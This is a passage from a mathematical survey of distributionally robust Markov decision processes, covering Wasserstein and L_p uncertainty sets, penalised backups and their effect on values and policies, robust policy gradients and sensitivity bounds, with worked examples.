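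In the extreme case of a single sample $z$, with $V(y)=y^2$ under $W_2$, the estimate is $(|z|-\delta)^2$, or zero if $|z|<\delta$. For a standard normal law and $\delta=0.1$, these estimates average 0.850, while the correct value is 0.81. The average equals the $W_\infty$ worst case in the table, because an adversary given one next state at a time cannot shift its budget from states where $V$ is flat to states where it is steep. Wang and colleagues remove the bias with multi-level Monte Carlo, which combines estimates from randomly chosen sample sizes so that their errors cancel on average. They prove that these estimates are unbiased and have bounded variance for five kinds of uncertainty set, including Wasserstein balls.

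### Charging a fixed price

Yang also studies a version in which the modeller fixes the price and drops the ball. The adversary may choose any law, but pays $\lambda$ times the $p$-th power of its Wasserstein distance from the nominal one at every step. Yang minimises costs and lets the adversary change the law of the random disturbance that drives the system. In terms of rewards and next states, the backup is

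$$(T_\lambda V)(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\mathbb E_{P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)}\inf_y\big\{\gamma V(y)+\lambda\,d(X,y)^p\big\}\Big].$$

For a given action this is a plain expectation under $P_0$, so the sampling bias described above does not arise. The search over $\lambda$ is gone too, though the search over $y$ remains. Yang's duality result links the two versions state by state:

$$(TV)(s)=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\big[(T_\lambda V)(s)-\lambda\delta^p\big].$$

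With a fixed penalty coefficient on transport, the effective radius varies between actions, because the adversary moves probability mass farther where $V$ is steeper. Suppose $V(y)=y^2$, $p=2$, and the coefficient in $T_\lambda$ is $9\gamma$. The adversary then moves every next state a tenth of the way to zero. The effective radius is 0.1 for an action whose next state has second moment 1, but only 0.02 for an action that always leads to $y=0.2$.

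The fixed-price problem still yields a guarantee for the ball. The operator $T_\lambda$ is monotone and a contraction with factor $\gamma$, for the same reasons as the robust backup. With bounded rewards it has one bounded fixed point, $U_\lambda$. Subtracting a constant $c$ from $V$ lowers $T_\lambda V$ by $\gamma c$, so with $c=\lambda\delta^p/(1-\gamma)$ the function $W=U_\lambda-c$ satisfies $W=T_\lambda W-\lambda\delta^p\le TW$. As with the penalised backup, this makes $W$ a lower bound on the robust value function $V^*$, so

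$$V^*(s)\ \ge\ U_\lambda(s)-\frac{\lambda\delta^p}{1-\gamma}$$

for every price $\lambda$. A modeller can solve the fixed-price problem at several prices and keep the best bound at each state. The bound is usually loose, because the exact solution uses a different price for each state and action.

A fixed penalty coefficient is most useful when the system is linear and the costs are quadratic. Yang solves this case for $p=2$ with a modified Riccati equation, the matrix equation behind standard linear-quadratic control. The optimal action is a linear function of the state. When the disturbance samples average zero, the worst-case distribution rescales each sample and shifts it by an amount proportional to the state. As the penalty coefficient goes to infinity, the policy converges to the standard non-robust one.

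The solution exists only if the price is high enough. In one dimension, let the value function be $V(y)=-Py^2$ with $P>0$. The adversary minimises $-\gamma Py^2+\lambda(y-z)^2$. If $\lambda<\gamma P$, the damage grows faster than the charge, and the adversary sends the state to infinity. If $\lambda>\gamma P$, the minimum is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-\gamma P}\,\gamma P z^2,$$

so the fixed price multiplies the usual cost by a factor above 1, which becomes very large as $\lambda$ approaches $\gamma P$. A ball has no such threshold under $W_2$, because the search over $\lambda$ never settles on a price that is too low.

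### How the worst case responds to a change of policy

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by following the derivative of its value with respect to its parameters $\theta$. In a robust problem, a change in $\theta$ changes the value function $V$, which changes the worst-case law, which changes the value again. Differentiating the worst-case law directly would be difficult because it can jump. Hafsi and colleagues avoid this with an envelope argument. The worst-case law minimises the expectation, so a small adjustment of the law has no first-order effect, and only the change in $V$ matters.

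They treat problems with a finite horizon and no discounting. Let $G_t(s,a)$ be the worst-case value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$. If there is a single worst-case law $P^*$ and suitable smoothness conditions hold, the derivative of the robust value satisfies

$$\nabla_\theta V_t(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[G_t(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\mathbb E_{P^*}\nabla_\theta V_{t+1}\Big].$$

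Unrolling this over time gives the usual policy gradient, except that the states are drawn from the worst-case kernel instead of the nominal one. To sample from the worst-case kernel, an algorithm can draw a next state $z$ from the nominal simulator and move it to the $y$ that attains the infimum in $V^\lambda(z)$ at the optimal $\lambda$.

When several laws tie for the worst, the value has a kink, so its left and right derivatives differ. Hafsi and colleagues prove that the right-hand derivative of $G_t$ is the smallest expected derivative of $V_{t+1}$ over the tied laws, and the left-hand derivative is the largest.

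In the three-state example, let $V=(0,1,2+\theta)$, with the same nominal law and a $W_1$ ball of radius 0.2. At $\theta=0$, every downward move lowers the value by 1 per unit of distance, so many laws attain the worst case, and the probability they assign to state 2 ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. If $\theta$ rises slightly, the step from 2 to 1 becomes the steepest, so the adversary moves 0.2 of the mass along it and the worst case is $0.9+0.1\theta$. If $\theta$ falls slightly, the step from 1 to 0 is the steepest, so state 2 keeps all its mass and the worst case is $0.9+0.3\theta$. At $\theta=0$, the right derivative is therefore 0.1 and the left derivative is 0.3, in agreement with the theorem.

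The same example shows that the dual can give the wrong derivative when destinations tie. Hafsi and colleagues also derive a formula that differentiates $V^\lambda$ at the optimal dual multiplier and assigns each nominal state the tied destination with the smallest derivative. In the example, the multiplier is 1 and the formula moves all the mass out of state 2, which gives a right-hand derivative of 0 instead of 0.1. Moving all 0.3 would exceed the budget of 0.2, but the formula no longer contains the budget. They impose an extra stability condition that rules out such ties. Where the condition fails, they recommend the formula over worst-case laws instead.

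Ties are common for $p=1$ and for finite state spaces. For $p>1$ and Euclidean distance, each nominal state has a single best destination at any positive transport penalty if the reward plus the next value is convex in the next state. In finite problems, the tied laws form a polytope that linear programming can find, and the robust value of a policy is the minimum of finitely many smooth functions of $\theta$, each the policy's value under a fixed kernel built from corner points of the balls. Hafsi and colleagues use this structure to build an ascent method that tracks all the nearly tied kernels and looks for a direction that improves the policy under all of them. With exact computation, the method never lowers the robust value, and at its limit points no small change in the parameters improves that value to first order.

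## What a penalised backup does to values and actions

The exact Wasserstein backup requires a search over next states, which is hard when $V$ is a neural network. The penalised backup replaces that search with one subtraction. Let $T_0$ be the ordinary backup for the best policy under the nominal kernel, and let the radius $\delta$ be the same for every state and action. The penalised backup is then

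$$(\hat TV)(s)=(T_0V)(s)-\gamma\,\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(V).$$

The penalty depends on $V$ as a whole but is the same for every state and action. This makes $\hat T$ easy to compute, but $\hat T$ loses two useful properties of the robust backup. Because the penalty is uniform, it also has no effect on which policy is best.

### Loss of monotonicity

In the three-state example with $V=(0,1,3)$ and all the nominal mass on state 0, the simple formula for $W_1$ gave $-2\delta$, although the true worst case was 0. If the value of state 2 rises from 3 to 4, the Lipschitz constant becomes 3 and the formula gives $-3\delta$, while the true worst case is still 0. Under the formula, raising the value of a state that the nominal process cannot enter next therefore lowers the value of the present state.

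On a finite state space, the simple formula $\varphi(V)=\mathbb E_pV-\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(V)$ is monotone exactly when it equals the true worst case for every value function $V$. If it equals the true worst case, it is monotone, because a worst case over probability laws always is. The converse uses the fact that $\varphi$ is the exact worst case for an adversary who may use negative masses. Every $q$ available to that adversary satisfies $\mathbb E_qV\ge\varphi(V)$. If $\varphi$ is monotone, then $\varphi(V)\ge\varphi(0)=0$ whenever $V\ge0$, so $\mathbb E_qV\ge0$ for every non-negative $V$. Hence $q$ has no negative entries, so the adversary can choose only probability laws and $\varphi$ is the true worst case.

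For $W_1$, the formula is monotone if and only if every state has a nominal probability of at least $\delta$ divided by the distance to its nearest neighbour. With $p=(0.2,0.5,0.3)$, that means $\delta\le0.2$. The formula is exact for $V=(0,1,3)$ up to $\delta=0.3$, but for $V=(1,0,0)$ only up to $\delta=0.2$, because this function falls most steeply from state 0, which has probability 0.2. For a deterministic transition, the formula is not monotone at any positive radius.

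Monotonicity makes a greedy policy optimal. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026), for example, uses the monotonicity of the exact backup to prove that its fixed point is at least as good in every state as the value of any policy. The penalised backup has no such guarantee. Suppose state A gives a reward of 0 and always leads back to itself. In state B, the decision maker chooses a reward of either 10 or 0 and then moves to A. The states are 1 apart, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.2$.

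| Choice in B | Robust values of A and B | Penalised values of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Take 10 | 0 and 10 | −18 and −8 |
| Take nothing | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Taking the 10 creates a gap of 10 between the states, so the penalty is $0.9\times0.2\times10=1.8$ at every step, or 18 in total. Refusing the money therefore has the higher penalised value in both states. Yet iterating $\hat T$, which maximises over actions one step at a time, converges to $(-18,-8)$, where the maximising action is to take the money. Searching directly for the policy with the highest penalised value can therefore give the opposite answer to iterating the penalised backup, and here the iteration gives the sensible one.

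### Loss of contraction

With $W_1$, the penalised backup also loses the robust backup's contraction factor of $\gamma$. Let $d$ be the smallest distance between two different states of a finite space. Two functions that differ by at most $m$ in every state have Lipschitz constants that differ by at most $2m/d$, so

$$\|\hat TV-\hat TW\|_\infty\le\gamma\Big(1+\frac{2\delta}{d}\Big)\|V-W\|_\infty.$$

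The bound is tight. When all the nominal mass is on state 0, $V=(0,0,0)$ and $W=(-1,1,1)$ differ by 1, but their penalised expectations are 0 and $-1-2\delta$. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.2$, the backup can multiply a difference by 1.26. The backup is a contraction only if $\delta<d(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, which for $d=1$ is about 0.056 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.005 at $\gamma=0.99$. As a grid becomes finer, $d$ goes to zero and so does the permitted radius.

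Value iteration with $\hat T$ nevertheless converges at every radius on a finite space if the gauge is finite. The reason it converges also explains how the penalty affects actions.

### A uniform penalty shifts all values equally

Subtracting a constant $c$ from $V$ lowers the ordinary backup by $\gamma c$ and leaves the gauge unchanged. Let $V^*$ be the nominal optimal value function, so that $T_0V^*=V^*$. Then

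$$\hat T(V^*-c)=V^*-\gamma c-\gamma\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(V^*),$$

and the right-hand side equals $V^*-c$ when $(1-\gamma)c=\gamma\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(V^*)$. The fixed point of the penalised backup is therefore

$$\hat V=V^*-\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(V^*)}{1-\gamma}.$$

$\hat T$ has no other fixed point. If $W$ is a fixed point of $\hat T$, then adding $\gamma\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(W)/(1-\gamma)$ to it gives the unique fixed point of $T_0$.

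Convergence follows from the same algebra. Starting from $V_0$, $k$ penalised backups give $T_0^kV_0-c_k$, where $c_0=0$ and $c_{k+1}=\gamma c_k+\gamma\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(T_0^kV_0)$. The first term is ordinary value iteration, and the constants $c_k$ converge because it does.

The penalty lowers the value of every action in every state by the same amount, so the greedy policy for $\hat V$ is also the greedy policy for $V^*$. At the fixed point, the penalty is equivalent to subtracting a constant from every reward, which Grand-Clément remarks never changes the optimal policies of an MDP. This holds for any radius and for any gauge that does not change when a constant is added to the value function.

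We can check this on the machine from the first section. Its nominal values were 60 and 30, with $\gamma=1/2$, and running fast was worth 1 more than running slow. If the two states are at distance 1 and every transition has a radius of 0.2, the shift is $0.5\times0.2\times30/0.5=6$, so the penalised values are 54 and 24. With these values, running fast is worth 54 and running slow 53, so the difference is still 1.

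In this example the penalty is also the exact worst case, in which slow runs break with probability 0.2, fast runs break with probability 0.4, and repairs fail with probability 0.2. The true robust policy is therefore to run fast, as it was without uncertainty. In general, if the simple formula is exact for $V^*$ at every state and action, $\hat V$ is also a fixed point of the true robust backup, and the nominal policy is robustly optimal. On a finite space with strictly positive nominal probabilities, the formula is exact for every small enough radius. A uniform ball in an integral probability metric can change decisions only where the formula is inexact, which is where the adversary runs out of probability to move.

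The shift result is elementary but does not seem to have a standard reference. The closest published result is for $R$-contamination, where the adversary replaces a fraction $R$ of the next-state law with any other law. The worst-case expectation is $(1-R)\,\mathbb E_{P_0}V+R\min V$. The last term is the same for every state and action, so it too only shifts the values, and the rest is an ordinary backup with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that the robust policy is the optimal policy of that ordinary problem, and presents this as a sign that the uncertainty set has limited applicability. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) assumes a fail state of value zero, which removes the shift, and concludes that a shorter effective horizon gives more robustness.

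A shorter horizon can, oddly, make a riskier action more attractive. With $R=0.2$, the machine's discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the lead of running fast over running slow grows from 1 to about 1.56. This happens because a breakdown reduces future income, and the contaminated problem gives the future less weight.

### What gives the penalty an effect on actions

Letting the radius vary is the simplest remedy. With a radius $\delta(s,a)$, the fixed point solves an ordinary MDP with rewards

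$$r(s,a)-\gamma\,\kappa\,\delta(s,a),\qquad \kappa=\rho_{\mathcal F}(\hat V).$$

The number $\kappa$ determines how much reward the penalty deducts for a given amount of uncertainty. If only fast runs of the machine are uncertain, again with radius 0.2, the penalised backup reproduces the robust values of the first section, 58 and 29. There $\kappa=29$, so the deduction is 2.9 per fast run, which makes running slow the better choice. Radii estimated from data also differ between actions. Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Value Iteration for s-rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that these radii shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, so the penalty favours actions that the data cover well.

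Varying radii bring back the trouble with contraction, however, because the shift argument no longer applies. Suppose state A earns 0 forever with no uncertainty, and state B earns $-1$ forever with $\delta=0.2$. The states are 1 apart and $\gamma=0.9$. Starting from zero, each penalised backup replaces $V(B)$ with $-1+0.9\,V(B)-0.18\,|V(B)|$, which is $-1+1.08\,V(B)$ for negative values. The iteration runs off to minus infinity. The true robust value of B is only $-10$, since no law can make things worse than staying there. For $W_1$ on a finite space, a unique fixed point exists if

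$$\gamma\,(\delta_{\max}-\delta_{\min})<d\,(1-\gamma),$$

so the spread of the radii matters and their common level does not.

Radii can also vary by accident. In tasks that end, programs usually assign a value of zero after the last step, with no penalty, which amounts to setting the radius to zero once the episode is over. Every earlier step is still penalised, which favours policies that finish early. At $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to as much as 10. This is harmless if the episode ends at a goal, but if it ends when a walking robot falls over, the penalty lowers the value of walking relative to falling.

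A second remedy is to use a penalty that depends on where the action leads. The local slopes in the previous section give such a penalty. Kumar and colleagues get a similar effect by forbidding the adversary to use transitions that have zero nominal probability. The gauge then measures how much $V$ varies among only the permitted next states, so it differs between actions. For the machine, a slow run has one permitted outcome and incurs no penalty, while a fast run has two and incurs the full penalty. The drawback, which Kullback-Leibler sets share, is that a deterministic transition gets no protection.

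Zhou and colleagues offer another local penalty, which they call double sampling. The program draws two next states $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ from the nominal simulator and backs up

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\Big[\tfrac12\big(V(s_1')+V(s_2')\big)-\delta\,\big|V(s_1')-V(s_2')\big|\Big].$$

The penalty on an action is proportional to the typical difference in value between two of its own outcomes. For the machine, only running fast has uncertain outcomes, so only that action is penalised, and the policy switches to running slow once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.24.

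The exact robust backup needs no remedy, because it distinguishes between transitions near the steep part of $V$ and those far from it. Take $V=(0,1,3)$ and a $W_1$ ball of radius 0.2. One action always leads to state 1. Another leads to state 2 with probability 0.35 and to state 0 otherwise, so its expected value is slightly higher, at 1.05. The simple formula deducts 0.4 from both and ranks the second action higher. The true worst cases are 0.8 and 0.65, so the exact backup ranks the first action higher. They differ because the adversary can exploit the steep drop from state 2 only when the action can lead there.

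### Linear features

The shift result applies directly to one of the few robust methods designed for large state spaces. It is the method of Zhou and colleagues, with value functions $V_w(s)=w^\top\psi(s)$ that are linear in the features. Their Proposition 1 gives

$$\inf_q\mathbb E_qV_w=\mathbb E_{P_0}V_w-\delta\,\|w_{2:d}\|,$$

where $w_{2:d}$ is the weight vector without the bias. The infimum runs over all $q$ in the ball whose entries sum to one, including those with negative entries.

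The proof replaces the search over laws with a search over average features. Let $y$ be the change in the average feature vector when $q$ replaces the nominal law. Its first entry is zero because the constant feature has the same average under both laws. If the features are linearly independent, signed changes to the nominal law can produce any $y$ whose first entry is zero. The ball limits the length of $y$ to $\delta$, and the expectation of $V_w$ changes by $w^\top y$. The adversary therefore does best by choosing a $y$ of length $\delta$ with $y_{2:d}$ pointing opposite to $w_{2:d}$, which lowers the expectation by $\delta\,\|w_{2:d}\|$.

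Zhou and colleagues justify allowing negative entries by pointing to the case where the nominal probabilities are positive and the radius is small, but a weaker condition is enough. For Euclidean length, the formula is exact whenever some valid probability distribution has the adversary's target as its average features, which means that the target lies in the convex hull of the feature vectors. In the three-state example with features $1$, $i$ and $i^2$, the formula for $p=(0.2,0.5,0.3)$ is exact up to $\delta\approx0.71$. It is exact for small radii even with all the mass on state 1, because the adversary can shift mass to state 0. With all the mass on state 0, it fails at every radius. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which makes the same relaxation for other balls, acknowledges that it may admit "absurd models" and make policies needlessly conservative.

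The practical attraction is that one sampled next state $s'$ suffices. The quantity

$$r(s,a)+\gamma V_w(s')-\gamma\delta\,\|w_{2:d}\|$$

is an unbiased estimate of the relaxed backup, unlike the sampled Wasserstein backup, which was biased upwards. But the penalty in it is the same for every state and action.

Approximation does not change this. The algorithm's critic, which estimates values, evaluates a policy by alternating backups with a projection onto the closest combination of features. Because the features include a constant, the projection preserves a constant shift. The critic therefore converges to the same non-bias weights as a non-robust critic, and only the bias falls, by $\gamma\delta\,\|w_{2:d}\|/(1-\gamma)$. The actor, which adjusts the policy, uses the temporal-difference error (the sampled backup minus the current value estimate) as a measure of whether an action did better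 than expected. At convergence, this error is the same as in ordinary training.

Zhou and colleagues prove that their method approaches the optimal robust policy, up to approximation and sampling errors. This is compatible with the shift result because, if the features can represent the values exactly, the optimal policy for the relaxed set is the nominal optimal policy.

Their Lemma 1 gives a radius below which the projected backup for a fixed policy is a contraction:

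$$\delta<\lambda_{\min}\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Psi^\top D_\pi\Psi$, where $\Psi$ has the feature vectors as rows and $D_\pi$ weights each state by how often the policy visits it under the nominal kernel. When this eigenvalue is small, the norm of the weights can change a lot while the value function barely changes. The proof uses $\lambda_{\min}$ to bound the change in the norm, but $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$ would suffice. For the three-state features with equal visits to each state and $\gamma=0.9$, using the square root raises the limit from about 0.0045 to about 0.022.

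The shift argument shows that a unique fixed point exists for any radius, but the lemma still matters for the proof that the sampled algorithm converges. It also avoids a condition from earlier work that no distribution in the set may raise a nominal probability by a factor of $1/\gamma$ or more. Zhou and colleagues show that for $\phi$-divergence sets, such as Kullback-Leibler balls, no positive radius guarantees this condition for every nominal model, because multiplying a tiny probability by $1/\gamma$ hardly changes the divergence.

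With neural networks, they subtract the norm of all the network's parameters except the last layer's bias, and acknowledge that this may not correspond to any uncertainty set. Weight decay adds a norm to the training loss to shrink the parameters, whereas their algorithm computes the norm from the previous round's parameters and puts it in the regression target as a fixed number. This lowers every target equally, so the network can fit the change by adjusting only its last bias. Something other than the fixed point of the penalised backup must therefore explain the robustness they report in experiments.

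### Balls in $L_p$ norms

An $L_p$ ball limits the $p$-norm of the vector of errors in the transition probabilities. From here on, $p$ and $q$ are exponents with $1/p+1/q=1$. The corresponding test functions have $q$-norm at most 1, and Kumar and colleagues work out the gauge:

$$\kappa_q(V)=\min_\omega\|V-\omega\|_q,$$

where $\omega$ is a constant subtracted from every value. For a state-action rectangular set with radii $\beta_{s,a}$ small enough to keep all probabilities non-negative, they prove that the robust backup is the ordinary one minus $\gamma\beta_{s,a}\,\kappa_q(V)$.

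| Ball | Gauge $\kappa_q(V)$ | For $V=(0,1,3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | half the range | 1.5 |
| $L_2$ | root of the summed squared deviations from the mean | 2.16 |
| $L_\infty$ | summed absolute deviations from the median | 3 |

The $L_1$ ball is the total variation ball in its other convention, hence the gauge of 1.5 instead of 3.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that policies whose value functions vary little are more robust. Such policies do lose less when we compare fixed policies, since each policy's value falls by a constant proportional to its own gauge. But if all the radii are equal, the robust backup selects the nominal optimum rather than favouring policies with less variation, because the nominal optimum still has the highest value even if its deduction is larger.

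### State-rectangular sets and randomised actions

In a state-rectangular set, the adversary has one budget for all the actions in a state and must divide it before the decision maker draws an action. It puts the whole budget on one action if the policy always takes that action, but has to spread it if the policy randomises. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) finds that the adversary's best split of a budget $\beta_s$ gives an effective radius of $\beta_s\|\pi_s\|_q$, where $\pi_s$ is the vector of action probabilities in state $s$. For $q=2$, this norm is 1 for a deterministic policy and $1/\sqrt{A}$ for a uniform policy over $A$ actions.

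Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, built a theory on this product. For $L_2$ balls of radius $\alpha_s$ around the rewards and $\beta_s$ around the transition probabilities, their penalty is

$$\|\pi_s\|\,\big(\alpha_s+\gamma\beta_s\|V\|\big).$$

Uncertain rewards alone produce a penalty on the policy, like those many reinforcement learning algorithms already use to keep policies random. Uncertain transitions add a factor that depends on the value function, which explains the term "twice regularised".

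Their penalty contains $\|V\|$ rather than $\kappa_2(V)$ because their errors need not sum to zero. Kumar and colleagues call this unrealistic, since the perturbed probabilities then need not sum to one. For the machine's values of 60 and 30, $\|V\|$ is about 67 and $\kappa_2(V)$ is about 21, and adding a positive constant to every reward would widen the gap.

Derman and colleagues impose two upper bounds on the transition radius. One, roughly $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{S})$ for $S$ states, ensures contraction. The other ensures monotonicity, which they need to prove optimality. This second bound is the minimum of $u^\top P_0(\cdot\mid s,\cdot)\,v$ over non-negative vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1. It equals the smallest nominal transition probability out of state $s$, although they describe its meaning as unclear. The entries of each vector sum to at least 1, so the product is at least the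 smallest probability, and it reaches that value when $u$ and $v$ put all their weight on the corresponding entry. If any transition out of a state has nominal probability zero, the bound therefore allows no positive radius there. The formula lost its monotonicity in the three-state example for the same reason, because state 0 held all the mass.

With the corrected gauge, Kumar and colleagues solve for the best policy in each state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the ordinary backup for action $a$, and let $\sigma=\alpha_s+\gamma\beta_s\,\kappa_q(V)$. The robust backup is the number $x$ that satisfies

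$$\sum_{a:\,Q(s,a)\ge x}\big(Q(s,a)-x\big)^p=\sigma^p,$$

and the best policy plays each action with $Q(s,a)\ge x$ in proportion to $(Q(s,a)-x)^{p-1}$. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) finds $x$ by sorting the actions and admitting them one at a time, best first, until the next one falls below the current $x$. Actions that trail the best by $\sigma$ or more never enter. This differs from the softmax policies of entropy-regularised methods, which give every action some probability.

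In the machine example, suppose $V=(60,30)$, the transitions have an $L_2$ budget of 0.2, and the rewards are known. The ordinary backups are 60 for running fast and 59 for running slow, and $\sigma=0.5\times0.2\times21.2\approx2.12$. Always running fast guarantees 57.88, while the best policy runs fast 68% of the time and guarantees 58.09. With an $L_1$ ball, the best policy puts equal probability on the top few actions. With an $L_\infty$ ball, the policy norm is the sum of the probabilities, which is always 1, so randomising gains nothing and the nominal policy is again optimal under a uniform radius.

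The closed forms make computation much faster. In a problem with 10 states and 10 actions, Kumar and colleagues found that value iteration for a state-rectangular $L_1$ set took 1.4 times as long as non-robust value iteration with their formula, and about 73,000 times as long with general-purpose solvers. On a 5-by-5 grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty and in 54.8 seconds by solving the worst-case problem at each step. Their experiment used a state-action rectangular set with equal radii everywhere. This is a fair test of speed, but such a set cannot change the policy if the penalty also applies at the end states.

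*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) reports that the optimal policy for the state-rectangular set was random in every experiment, and describes random policies as hard to interpret and implement. Grand-Clément gives the example of a doctor who would have to explain why a treatment was chosen at random. In the machine example, insisting on a single action lowers the guaranteed value of 58.09 by about 0.2.

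## Smooth value functions and sensitivity to model error

A uniform penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, but the constant it subtracts limits what a wrong model can cost. Let $V$ be the nominal optimal value function and $U$ the robust one, and give every state and action a $W_1$ ball of radius $\delta$. If rewards are bounded, then in every state

$$0\ \le\ V(s)-U(s)\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(V)}{1-\gamma}.$$

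The bound is useful only if $V$ has a modest Lipschitz constant. Smooth rewards and dynamics do not guarantee this, because in an unstable system a small difference in state can grow into a large difference in later reward. A Wasserstein adversary removes this sensitivity from $U$ but not from $V$.

### The sensitivity bound

The left inequality holds because the nominal law belongs to its own ball. For the right inequality, let $c$ be the right-hand side of the bound. Then $V-c$ is the fixed point of the penalised backup, and such a fixed point is never above the robust value function, so $U\ge V-c$. The adversary can lower the value by at most $\gamma\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(V)$ at each step, and $c$ is the discounted sum of these maximum losses.

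The machine with a radius of 0.2 on every transition attains the bound. Its values both fell by 6, from 60 and 30 to 54 and 24, and $c=0.5\times0.2\times30/0.5=6$. For any other integral probability metric, the gauge of $V$ replaces the Lipschitz constant. The bound also holds for $W_p$ balls with $p>1$, because they lie inside the $W_1$ ball of the same radius.

The same argument works for a fixed policy, so the nominal optimal policy earns at least $V-c$ under every kernel in the set. Since $U$ cannot exceed $V$, solving the robust problem raises the guaranteed value by at most $c$. If the nominal model is right, the robust policy earns at least $U\ge V-c$, so it loses at most $c$. Both the gain and the loss are therefore small when $c$ is small compared with the values at stake. When only fast runs of the machine are uncertain, $c$ is still 6, but from the working state the robust policy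 raises the guarantee by only 3, from 55 to 58, and loses 2 under the nominal model.

### Müller's comparison of two models

Bounds of this kind are older than the Wasserstein literature on robust control. Müller, in *How Does the Solution of a Markov Decision Process Depend on the Transition Probabilities?*, the preprint of a 1997 article, compared two MDPs with different kernels $P$ and $Q$ over a finite horizon. Let $V_n$ be the optimal value under $P$ with $n$ periods left, and let $\Delta(s)$ be the largest distance, over the available actions, between the two laws of the next state from $s$. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the two optimal values differ by at most $g_n(s)$, where $g_0=0$ and

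$$g_{n+1}(s)=\gamma\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(V_n)\,\Delta(s)+\gamma\,\sup_a\mathbb E_{Q(\cdot\mid s,a)}\,g_n.$$

The first term is the error from using the wrong law once, and the second is the error from later periods. If $\Delta(s)\le\delta$ everywhere and the gauges stay below some number $\rho$, then $g_n$ stays below $\gamma\delta\rho/(1-\gamma)$, which is the bound above. Müller's version depends on where the models disagree. An error in a state that the process cannot reach from $s$ adds nothing to $g_n(s)$, whereas it enters the uniform bound at every state.

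One of his applications is an inventory with a fixed cost for each order, a holding cost per unit in stock and a penalty per unit of unmet demand. The fixed cost destroys convexity, but the value function remains Lipschitz. Let $m$ be the larger of the two unit costs. With $n$ periods left, the Lipschitz constant is at most $m(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1})$, and replacing one demand distribution with another at $W_1$ distance $\delta$ changes the optimal cost by at most

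$$m\,\delta\,\big(1+2\gamma+3\gamma^2+\dots+n\gamma^{n-1}\big).$$

The coefficients grow because a wrong forecast in one period also makes the stock wrong in every later period. As the horizon lengthens, the sum approaches $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

His other application shows why it helps to choose test functions that suit the problem. A job seeker pays for each new offer and may stop at any time and take the best one so far. The value function is increasing and convex in the best offer, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Müller therefore uses only test functions with these properties. They generate the stop-loss distance, which is the largest difference between $\mathbb E\max(X-t,0)$ and $\mathbb E\max(Y-t,0)$ over all thresholds $t$. An offer that is always 10 and one that is 9 or 11 with equal probability are at $W_1$ distance 1 but at stop-loss distance 1/2. The gauge of the value function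 is at most 1 for both classes of test functions, so the smaller class halves the bound in this example.

### When the value function is Lipschitz

To use the sensitivity bound before solving the MDP, a modeller must bound $\mathrm{Lip}(V)$ from the rewards and the kernel. Suppose that, for every action, the reward has Lipschitz constant at most $L_r$ as a function of the state, and that

$$W_1\big(P_0(\cdot\mid s,a),P_0(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\ \le\ L_P\,d(s,s').$$

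The constant $L_P$ limits how far one step can drive neighbouring states apart. If a function $W$ has Lipschitz constant $\ell$, its expected next values from $s$ and $s'$ differ by at most $\ell L_P\,d(s,s')$. The backup $T_0W$ therefore has Lipschitz constant at most $L_r+\gamma L_P\ell$, since taking the maximum over actions cannot increase it. Value iteration from zero produces the geometric series $L_r(1+\gamma L_P+(\gamma L_P)^2+\dots)$, and if $\gamma L_P<1$ the limit satisfies

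$$\mathrm{Lip}(V)\ \le\ \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_P}.$$

Hinderer (2005) gives general tools for such arguments in *Lipschitz Continuity of Value Functions in Markovian Decision Processes*. He also covers problems in which the set of available actions varies with the state, and measures that variation with the Hausdorff distance. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) uses the condition $\gamma L_P<1$ to obtain a single Lipschitz bound for a family of MDPs whose rewards and transition kernel drift.

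Together, the two bounds imply a gap of at most $\gamma\delta L_r/\big((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_P)\big)$. The table shows how quickly this bound grows with $L_P$ for $\gamma=0.9$, $L_r=1$ and $\delta=0.01$.

| $L_P$ | Bound on $\mathrm{Lip}(V)$ | Bound on the gap $V-U$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 9 |
| 1.2 | none | none |

A gap of 0.9 can occur. Suppose the state is a position on a long line, the reward equals the position, and the nominal process stays where it is. The adversary pushes the state down by 0.01 at every step, so after $t$ steps the reward is lower by $0.01t$. The discounted total is $0.01\times0.9/0.1^2=0.9$ if the process starts far enough from the lower end. If rewards lay between 0 and 1, values would lie between 0 and 10, so a gap of 9 would be almost uninformative.

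At $L_P=1.2$ the series diverges, but $V$ may still be Lipschitz. Suppose the next position is $2x+a$, the controller may choose any number $a$, and the reward depends only on $x$. Then $L_P=2$, but the controller can reach any position from any other in one step, so the values of two states differ only by their current rewards, and $\mathrm{Lip}(V)$ is at most $L_r$. The condition is too strict here because it is based on taking the same action in both states, whereas the controller can choose different actions to correct a deviation.

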